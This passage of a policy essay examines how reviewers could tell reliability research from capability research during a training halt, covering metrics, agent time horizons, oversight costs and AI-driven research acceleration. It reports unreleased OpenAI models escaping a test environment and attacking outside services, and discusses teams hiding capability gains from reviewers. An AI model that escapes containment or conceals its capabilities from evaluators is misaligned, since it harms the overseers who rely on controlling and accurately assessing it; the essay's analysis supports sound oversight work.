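| Prompt robustness | 0.15 |

With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on two benchmarks is also a poor substitute for a general capability score, and the accuracy and reliability scores come from the same runs.

The Brier result agrees with the findings of Ren and colleagues, but the calibration result does not. Overconfidence may explain the difference, because an agent that always claims near-certainty becomes better calibrated whenever it fails less often. Many of the agents on τ-bench were severely overconfident. Whether calibration tracks capability therefore depends on the models and tasks, so a drafter can't put it on a permanent list of safe metrics.

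The correlation of 0.88 for overall reliability is consistent with the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy, because correlation shows only whether two measures rise together, not how much each rises. In the tracker, 10 more points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 more reliability.

A correlation across models also can't show what a particular project improves. More accurate models are usually newer, and their developers may also have worked on calibration and rule-following, which would make the measures rise together even if neither caused the other. The Brier score tracks capability across models, yet Damani and colleagues improved it without any capability gain by rewarding honest confidence. Conversely, prompt robustness has little relation to accuracy in the tracker, but a team could improve it by training on a large set of difficult tasks that also teach new skills.

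### Measuring one project before and after

The Princeton metrics and the correlation test work better together. The metrics show whether reliability improved, and the data from other models show how much improvement would normally come with a given gain in capability. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Before training starts, agree on the metrics, the benchmarks, the number of runs and the largest capability gain that the reviewer will treat as negligible.
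2. Build a general capability score from benchmarks that the team has not trained on. The reviewer chooses some of them.
3. Test the starting model, the trained model and a control model from an identical run without the method under review. Use the same scaffold for all three.
4. Use results from other models to estimate the reliability score that usually goes with each level of capability.
5. Compare the trained model with the control to see what the method did, and with the starting model to see what the whole run did.

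Two hypothetical projects start from the same agent. The first trains the agent to report honest confidence, with a control run that uses the same tasks but rewards only right answers. The second uses reinforcement learning on long tasks, which its team describes as reliability work. The scores in the table are invented, except for the "usual" Brier metric, which comes from a straight line fitted to the tracker's 15 agents. Capability is measured in standard deviations across the comparison models, with the starting model set to 0.

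| Measure | Starting model | Control run | Honest-confidence training | Long-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability score | 0 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.45 |
| Agent task success | 60% | 66% | 65% | 74% |
| Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Brier metric, measured | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Brier metric, usual at that success rate | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Honest-confidence training raises the Brier metric 0.09 above its usual level and leaves the agent slightly less capable than the control. Agents in the tracker typically differ from that level by about 0.05, so a gap of 0.09 is noticeable, although the jump in discrimination is stronger evidence. The method produced a reliability gain, while the rise in capability since the start of training came from the ordinary reward for right answers, as it did in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

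Long-task training also raises the Brier metric, from 0.72 to 0.80. An agent with 74% task success would usually score 0.81, so the capability gain is enough to explain the improvement. On these figures the project is capability research, even though the team could truthfully report that its agent had become more reliable.

The 1-point difference in task success between the control and the honest-confidence model means little unless the test is large. Running the 165 GAIA tasks five times gives 825 attempts per system. If the attempts are independent, the difference between two systems with success rates near 65% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of nearly 6 points to a gain of nearly 4. The 26 τ-bench tasks give 130 attempts and a standard error of about 6 points. A standard error of 1 point would require about 4,550 attempts per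 system.

A small test can therefore make a capability gain look like no change. The reviewer should require the whole plausible range for the gain to lie below the agreed limit, instead of accepting a result that is "not significant". If the limit were a gain of 3 points, the 825 attempts would be too few to clear the project, but 4,550 attempts with the same 1-point loss would be enough. This rule gives the team a reason to run a large enough test. Such a test would take a larger share of a small team's resources, so an agency might have to supply the computing.

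### Ceilings and chosen metrics

A large test can still miss a gain if the benchmark is too easy. OpenAI's check on instruction-ranking training included a mathematics test on which the model already scored 93%, so the test could show a gain of at most 7 points. If the starting model already scores near the maximum on a capability benchmark, the reviewer should replace it with a harder one.

The same problem affects reliability metrics. Eight of the 15 agents in Princeton University's tracker, including the weakest, already have a perfect score for handling tool faults. A project that made agents better at recovering from failures could show no gain, and a reviewer might conclude that it had no safety benefit. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of each task by renaming fields, changing the order of responses or adding faults. Harder versions would leave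 more room for improvement, and agents could not look up the answers.

Teams can also choose metrics that favor their results. Calibration error alone would not reveal the flaw in the invoice agent that states 95% confidence every time, so the reviewer should always ask for a measure of discrimination too.

Developers normally want to show that their models are capable, but under a restriction on capability research, a team seeking permission would benefit if the trained model appeared no more capable than the control. The team could hide a gain by using a poor scaffold, limiting how long the model may reason, or picking benchmarks unrelated to the skills taught in training. The reviewer should therefore run the capability tests independently, with the best available scaffold and ample compute.

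The Princeton group chose its metrics before running any experiments so that its expectation of slow progress could not influence which ones it picked. It also warns that developers could raise their scores without fixing the underlying failures. Choosing the metrics in advance would not prevent that, because a team that knows the test can train for it. The reviewer should therefore withhold some reliability tasks and some capability benchmarks until training is over.

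## Estimating how much autonomy a gain makes worth using

A project can pass the capability test and still change how much work firms leave to unsupervised agents. To estimate that change, a reviewer needs to know how long an agent can work before it is likely to fail, and whether a firm saves money by not checking the agent's work.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability s, and one wrong step ruins the job. It finishes an n-step job with probability sⁿ, so the longest job it can finish with probability q has ln q / ln s steps.

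| Success per step | Steps finished with even odds | With 80% odds | With 99% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate. But a firm that needs 99% of its jobs done right can use an agent that makes one error per 1,000 steps only for jobs of about ten steps or fewer.

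Like the earlier 500-step example, the formula assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected. It also assumes that every step is equally risky. Agents do better than the formula predicts if their errors come in bunches, as when an agent misreads a supplier's name and then uses the wrong name five times. The same number of errors then falls in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

Experiments partly support the formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs in which success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, as it would if every step had the same chance of failure. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model, and success fell fastest in a task where one misapplied edit spoiled every later step. A per-step success rate measured on one kind of work therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

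### The half-life model

Step counts are hard to compare across agents, because one agent's step may be a keystroke and another's a whole file. Time horizons avoid this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated each agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of known length.

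Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that these curves have their shape because an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in any minute. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, h, and its chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

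The model gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. Ord calculated that, at the seven-month doubling time METR had measured, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. Horizons have since doubled faster, which would shorten the delay in proportion.

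The model did fairly well at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The model did much worse on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), which predicts an 80% horizon of 289 × 0.322, or about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published, yet its 80% horizon was shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's explanation that the model's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. A drafter who used the 50% horizon to measure how long firms could leave an agent alone would have seen a large advance, though there was none at 80%.

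Some of the gap may be noise. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the upper limit of METR's range for the 50% horizon was over 20 hours, which METR did not believe. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks, in which the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The figures of 289 and 27 minutes come from the older set, so a reviewer should not compare them with later ones.

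Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull. Its parameter k equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls during a task. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Even k = 0.6 doesn't explain Opus 4.5, and Ord says the result puzzles him.

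The table applies four curves to the 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The last two also pass through the measured 80% horizon. METR uses log-logistic curves.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Weibull through both measured points | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| Log-logistic through both measured points | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

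Nobody has measured the figures in the last column, and a horizon of a few seconds mostly reflects how badly the curves extrapolate. METR's researchers said in 2025 that their data could not support confident estimates even at 95%, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". An agreement should not define a limit by a 99% horizon read off a fitted curve.

### Failures that cluster in particular tasks

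A falling failure rate can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even if the agent doesn't become safer to leave alone the longer it works. For example, an agent might always finish half of its tasks, whatever their length, and fail the rest at a constant rate with a half-life of 37 minutes. It would succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and almost exactly 50% of 289-minute tasks, which matches Opus 4.5, although no task becomes safer as the agent works through it.

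Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the failure rate is constant, the horizon at which two runs both succeed is half the ordinary horizon. It is shorter than half if the rate falls during a task, and longer if the rate rises.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older data, the evidence favored a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR got its human completion times. Nine of ten strong models show a rising rate when the test includes all tasks, but none does when it includes only tasks that METR had timed people on. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every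 length, which the data can't confirm. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding.

The mixture is better established. Zhao cites an analysis in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. A firm could leave an agent alone on the tasks it nearly always finishes, if someone, or the agent itself, can tell which tasks those are.

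### When a firm can stop checking

Let r be the cost of having a person check one case and L the cost of an error that gets through. If the agent is right with probability p, unchecked work costs (1 − p) × L per case on average. Checking every case costs r, assuming that the checker catches every error. Unchecked work pays when

(1 − p) × L < r

If checking a case costs r = $20 and an error costs L = $500, skipping the check saves money only when the agent is wrong in less than 4% of cases. At 90% accuracy, errors in unchecked work would cost an average of $50 a case, so the firm keeps checking. The invoice agent gets 38 of 40 entries right, so its errors would cost an average of $25 a case, which is still more than the cost of checking.

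Now suppose that the 90% agent learns to recognise its doubtful cases, perhaps through the abstention training described earlier. It refers 20% of cases to a person and is wrong on 1% of the rest:

0.2 × $20 + 0.8 × 1% × $500 = $4 + $4 = $8

The cost falls from $20 to $8 a case although the agent has learned nothing new. If it handled every case, it would still get ten in 100 wrong, but about nine of those ten are now among the 20 it refers. Without referrals, its accuracy would have to rise from 90% to 98.4% to bring the cost down to $8.

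The saving depends entirely on how well the agent ranks its own answers. If it referred 20% of cases at random, the cost would be $44, and the firm would do better to check everything. This is a realistic outcome, because the most accurate agent in Princeton's reliability tracker ranks its answers barely better than chance.

The same costs determine the confidence target. Compared with referring a case, entering it without a check saves $20 if the entry is correct and costs an extra $480 if it is wrong. This 24-to-1 ratio is the penalty for a 96% target under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. A firm whose errors cost less should set a lower target.

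The value of the gain also varies between firms:

| Cost of an error | No checks, no referrals | Check every case | Refer 20%, leave the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $20 | $4.80 |
| $500 | $50 | $20 | $8 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $20 | $44 |

Referral changes a firm from full checking to mostly unsupervised work only in the middle row. Where an error costs $100, the firm was already not checking, so human involvement rises because the new agent sends a fifth of its cases to a person. Where an error costs $5,000, the firm still checks every case. More generally, cutting the error rate on unreferred cases from 10% to 1% makes it worthwhile to leave those cases unchecked when a check costs between 1% and 10% as much as an error. A reviewer can use that range without knowing a firm's exact costs.

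The calculation also applies to jobs of many steps. At a threshold of 96%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can do jobs of about four steps unchecked, and one that gets 99.9% right can do jobs of about 41 steps. This assumes that r and L stay the same as jobs get longer, but both probably rise, since a long job takes longer to check and does more damage if it goes wrong.

As with safety scores, an average can hide a rare disaster. A $5 million mistake that happens once in a million cases costs an average of $5 per case, but that average won't reassure a firm that could not survive the mistake.

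### Evidence that unreliability holds agents back

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how firms supervise agents. Its survey covered 306 people who build agents, but its main findings come from the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use, and from 20 interviews with development teams. About 38% ranked core technical performance as their top priority in development, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance includes robustness and scalability as well as reliability, so at most 38% put reliability first.

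These teams reach production by limiting what their agents can do. About 68% of the deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% take fewer than five. At 99% success per step, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 use workflows that developers defined in advance. Some teams already do something close to the referral calculation. A second model scores the agent's answers, and experts review the low-confidence ones and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

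This pattern fits the claim that unreliability limits autonomy. But the data are from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. If so, firms would keep some checks even after the calculation no longer justified them.

In *It's time to be right*, based on a 2026 talk, Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services says he expects defect rates to limit the market for agents more than capabilities will. He sorts uses by how frequent and how serious the defects are, which correspond to (1 − p) and L in the checking calculation. He argues that when defects are rare but serious, only experts who can review and debug the work will get much value from agents, whereas anyone can use them when defects are rare and minor. Brooker calls this a hypothesis, and his company sells tools for making agents more correct.

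The US government has made a similar claim about security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, asked for comments on agent security in early 2026. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) quotes its statement that security problems may make agents less reliable and less useful, "stymieing widespread adoption". The agency offered this as a possibility when explaining why it wanted comments, and did not cite a measurement. If it is right, the instruction-ranking and CaMeL projects are also deployment-enabling, because they make agents harder to attack.

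The Princeton researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the agent's output, from automation, where the output takes effect directly. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers reviewed the code. Unreliability limits unsupervised use much more than use in general, and a survey that counts "AI adoption" will tend not to separate the two.

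### When reviewers run out of time

Checking also depends on having enough people to do it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double output per engineer with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. The company got there in the tenth month, and review fell behind:

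| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | About 2 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company let machines take over much of the checking and sent more changes through with little human attention, without first showing that its agents had become reliable enough. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new repositories.

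These findings complicate the checking calculation because overloaded reviewers miss errors. If a check catches only a share c of errors, skipping it is worthwhile when c × (1 − p) × L is less than r. With a 90% accurate agent and the same costs as before, that happens once c falls below 40%. A firm whose reviewers approve changes without reading them gains little from the review and may as well drop it. Unsupervised use can therefore grow because human checking gets worse, even if the agent does not improve.

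Other studies of code review had similar findings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review in open-source AI projects tends to fall as signs of automation increase. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI had a human review. The typical rate for AI-written changes was 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used surveys and interviews and found no sign that using AI to review code removes the difficulty of a higher volume of code.

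It is less clear that AI-written code takes more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval or closure.

Better referral would relieve the shortage of review capacity, which is sometimes presented as a rival explanation to unreliability. If the company's agents had reliably picked out the 20% of changes that needed a person, each reviewer's load would have fallen to about 0.4 times its original level instead of doubling (3.1 × 0.2 ÷ 1.5). A shortage of reviewers therefore makes a method that flags doubtful work more valuable, whereas a method that only makes agents produce more work of the same quality would lengthen the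 queue.

### Liability, integration and running costs

Liability raises the cost of an error. The Princeton response cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. If legal costs raise L from $500 to $5,000, the agent in the example would have to be wrong in fewer than 0.4% of unchecked cases. More reliability helps but doesn't transfer the liability, and a firm may want a named person to approve each decision however rarely the agent fails.

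Connecting an agent to existing systems is a separate problem. A calibration method does not help an agent use a payment system that software cannot log in to. In five of the 20 cases Pan and colleagues studied, difficulty fitting agents into older systems and their security and compliance rules limited what the agents could do or where teams could deploy them.

Running costs can cancel the saving. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, in which one in five said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. About one in ten said so of agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months. Methods such as voting add to running costs because they run an agent several times on each case. If one run costs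 $3, running the agent five times instead of once adds $12 a case, which cancels the saving from referring a fifth of cases at $8 instead of checking everything at $20.

The McKinsey survey gives the best evidence that agents' errors are not the only obstacle. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller firms it stayed at 22%. Both groups can buy much the same models, so the models' reliability can't explain the difference by itself. The share of respondents who credit AI with any effect on operating profit also stayed flat, at 37%. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. McKinsey sells advice on helping organisations change, and its report gives no comparable figure for firms held back by errors.

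Fixed costs may explain part of the gap between large and small firms. Suppose connecting an agent to a firm's systems costs $60,000 and referral saves $12 a case. The firm needs 5,000 cases to recover the money. A large insurer might handle that many in a day, while a small firm with 40 invoices a month would need more than ten years. The same reliability gain would change how the insurer works but wouldn't help the small firm unless a software supplier spread the connection cost over many customers.

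No study has improved an agent's reliability while leaving everything else about a firm unchanged, so the share of unsupervised use that reliability alone would unlock is unknown. A reviewer can still use the checking calculation to estimate an upper limit, which assumes that firms respond only to costs. The reviewer can then get a lower figure by excluding uses where the law requires a person to approve each decision, where the agent can't reach the necessary systems, or where there are too few cases to repay the cost of connecting it. A team seeking permission should therefore supply the expected number of cases along with its estimates of r and L.

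## Judging whether wider use speeds up frontier development

A halt leaves existing models in use, so wider use is a concern only if it helps developers build more capable systems or is dangerous in itself.

Using AI models can be dangerous even without any new training. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describe how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. The reviewer should count a reliability method's effect on the likelihood of such incidents as part of its safety benefit, and judge its effect on frontier development separately.

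To judge the effect on development, the reviewer has to distinguish economic use from research use. Economic use is work for customers or employers, such as entering invoices. Research use is a developer's own use of agents to improve its models or training methods. Economic use can speed up development indirectly, through money, data or competition, while research use does so directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI research could therefore accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

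### Revenue that pays for computing power

If firms can leave agents unsupervised, they will probably buy more agent time, and the developer can spend the revenue on a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI companies already benefit from this loop.

A rough calculation suggests how much one method could speed up frontier development. Suppose it raises a developer's revenue by 10%, and the developer puts 10% more computation into its next training run. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the extra 10% equals three to four weeks of growth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how computation affects the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score from the research group Epoch AI. By their estimate, the resulting model would score about 0.6 points higher. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude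 Opus 4.7.

The true effect could be smaller, because investors rather than customers fund most of these companies' spending. It could be larger, because investors are betting on future sales, and evidence that agents had become dependable might attract far more than 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found no credible estimate of how funding responds to better models.

A training cap blocks the most direct way for revenue to speed up frontier development, because no amount of money can buy a legal training run above the limit. Revenue could still pay for staff and for smaller experiments, which use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing power went to final training runs. Whether revenue still speeds up progress during a halt therefore depends mainly on how well the agreement controls experiments.

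### Data gathered from use

As agents work, they leave records of what they tried and whether it succeeded. Developers can train on these records, and some researchers think data explains most of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

Less supervision doesn't necessarily produce better data, though. A bookkeeper who checks all 40 invoices an agent has entered gives 40 verdicts on its work. If the agent refers only the four entries it is unsure about, the bookkeeper gives four verdicts, and the firm would have to process ten times as many invoices to get 40. But each of those four is probably more useful for training, because the agent was unsure of the answer.

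The records also have to reach the developer, and a firm that handles other people's money may refuse to share them. A developer can get training data in other ways, such as by buying it or having models build practice tasks. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how much customer records contribute.

A cap would probably make the data channel more important, because a developer that cannot enlarge its training runs can still improve its training data. Training on existing text takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. At that rate, a developer could train a 27-billion-weight model on roughly 600,000 recorded runs of 100,000 tokens each before reaching 10²² FLOP, the threshold for oversight in both later drafts.

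### Competitive pressure

Dependable agents would also increase the reward for having the best model, which would give rivals a reason to develop faster. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced the statement in full.

The signatories know the industry well, but the competitive pressure they describe would exist without any particular reliability method, and a reviewer can't measure how much one project adds to it. A published method also becomes available to every rival at once, so it may reduce the leader's advantage instead of increasing it. Competition is therefore a weak reason to reject an individual project, though it is a good reason for a joint halt.

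A verified cap should ease the pressure, because each company would know that its rivals had stopped too. Companies would still compete on algorithms, scaffolds and reliability. If sales of reliable agents grew, companies would also have more to gain from persuading governments to lift the cap.

### How research agents feed back into better models

A frontier developer can use agents to write training code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which can do the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even without more researchers or computing power. A halt raises a similar question because it is meant to limit those inputs.

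Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1, and they estimate the last number at 6.5. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on Epoch's index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

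To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the evidence for any speed-up was inconclusive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). That makes the product of the three numbers about 0.56, so they conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. But they also think the effect of each point has been growing, and two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

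A product below 1 can still have a large effect. If the three numbers stayed constant, the feedback would multiply the long-run progress that comes from adding researchers and research computing by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If a halt froze all the inputs, progress would continue but gradually slow down, whereas it would speed up if the product exceeded 1.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided newer evidence in November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and thezvi reports that this included the analysis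 of bottlenecks.

The two findings are compatible. As *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Whether the data show an acceleration also depends on which models they include. Fist and Khan note that Epoch's index showed no recent acceleration as of August, while thezvi says it appears only when the data include companies' unreleased models.

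### How much AI research AI already leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a person. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

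By Anthropic's count, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and that nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index behind these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the use of AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

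The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% it led took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a job that nobody has sped up limit the overall gain. Anthropic has met this limit in practice because people now have to review more code than before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same law makes later gains larger. If Claude led 52% on the same assumptions, research could go 2.1 times as fast.

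OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more direct evidence on reliability, though it is also self-reported. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore finished less than half of these successful tasks alone, and the share for all such tasks must be lower still, because the figure leaves out failures. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

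Cunningham and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of research spending that goes to running agents. If a company spends its money efficiently, that share reflects how much the agents contribute. In their model, the research effort gained per capability point is this share multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 0.15 threshold, a company would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running agents. The factor comes from a 2023 study and may be out of date. OpenAI has said that the share of research computing it uses to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but has not disclosed the share itself.

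Outsiders depend on such statements. *When AI Builds AI*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in January 2026, concluded that evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. An agency that classifies reliability work would need the power to demand these figures.

Anthropic's figures also show how classification affects what a company reports. Anthropic said about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, when computing served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. A project that made research agents more dependable could easily be counted that way.

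### Why a gain in research agents could matter more

Suppose a method halves the time people spend helping an agent. A customer service team could handle up to twice as many complaints with the same staff, but resolving them wouldn't improve later agents. In AI research, the same method might cut a researcher's help from an hour per task to half an hour. The researcher could then supervise 16 tasks in an eight-hour day instead of eight, if the company had enough computing power. If those extra tasks led to a more efficient training algorithm, later models would be cheaper to train, including the models that do the next round of research.

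Research agents may also need reliability less. In the earlier calculation, a firm stops checking when errors are rare or cost little. If an agent proposes a faster way to train a model, a program can run the new code and time it, so a wrong proposal wastes only some computing power. Companies can already let agents do such work unsupervised. Greater reliability would matter more for work that is hard to check automatically, such as designing a model's architecture or interpreting an experiment.

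Making an agent more dependable also does not give it new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but found little more after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. An agent that did the same work more consistently would probably still have run out of ideas.

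Agents may be getting better at choosing what to try. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with researchers' and reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and very little of what agents write is high-level planning.

The other parts of training can also limit the gains from improving one part. If two processes each use half of the training computation, agents that eliminated the computation used by one would only double efficiency. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power produces more loss and repetition.

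Computing power for experiments may also limit any speedup. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power, using data from four AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. If it can't, more dependable research agents would mostly be left waiting for chips.

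### Research agents under a training cap

A cap on training runs does not stop agents from looking for better algorithms, which would weaken the cap. The table shows how long it would take for the compute a capability needs to fall from today's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²², with and without research agents doubling the pace of progress.

| Assumed yearly fall in computation | Time at that pace | Time if agents double the pace |
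|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (estimate for small runs) | 11.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold (estimate for frontier-scale runs) | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold (estimate that Scher and colleagues use) | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |

The first two rates come from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which supports Davidson's point that algorithms help less in small runs. But developers were scaling up, which may be why they found algorithms that suit large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a long-term limit on computing power, developers or their AI systems might search for methods that work well in small runs instead.

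OpenAI's experience this summer shows how quickly research can adapt to a restriction. In August the company tightened security around Astra, then its most capable model. Within a week, certain training experiments were using 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A cap on the largest models could similarly move researchers and chips to smaller ones unless the agreement also covered research on them.

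More dependable agents would also weaken restrictions on researchers. If a prohibition left 5% of frontier research effort in place, which is within the range Scher guessed, and agents tripled each remaining researcher's output, the effective level would be 15%. Monitoring researchers' employment status, as the MIRI draft proposes, would reveal people moving to a secret project but not the agents working for them.

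### What to ask about where a method will be used

Because the same method may do little in an accounting office and a great deal in an AI company, a reviewer needs to know where it will go. These questions cover the main differences:

1. Who will use it? A frontier developer can put the method into its own research agents straight away. A company that sells accounting software usually can't, and it may not train models at all.
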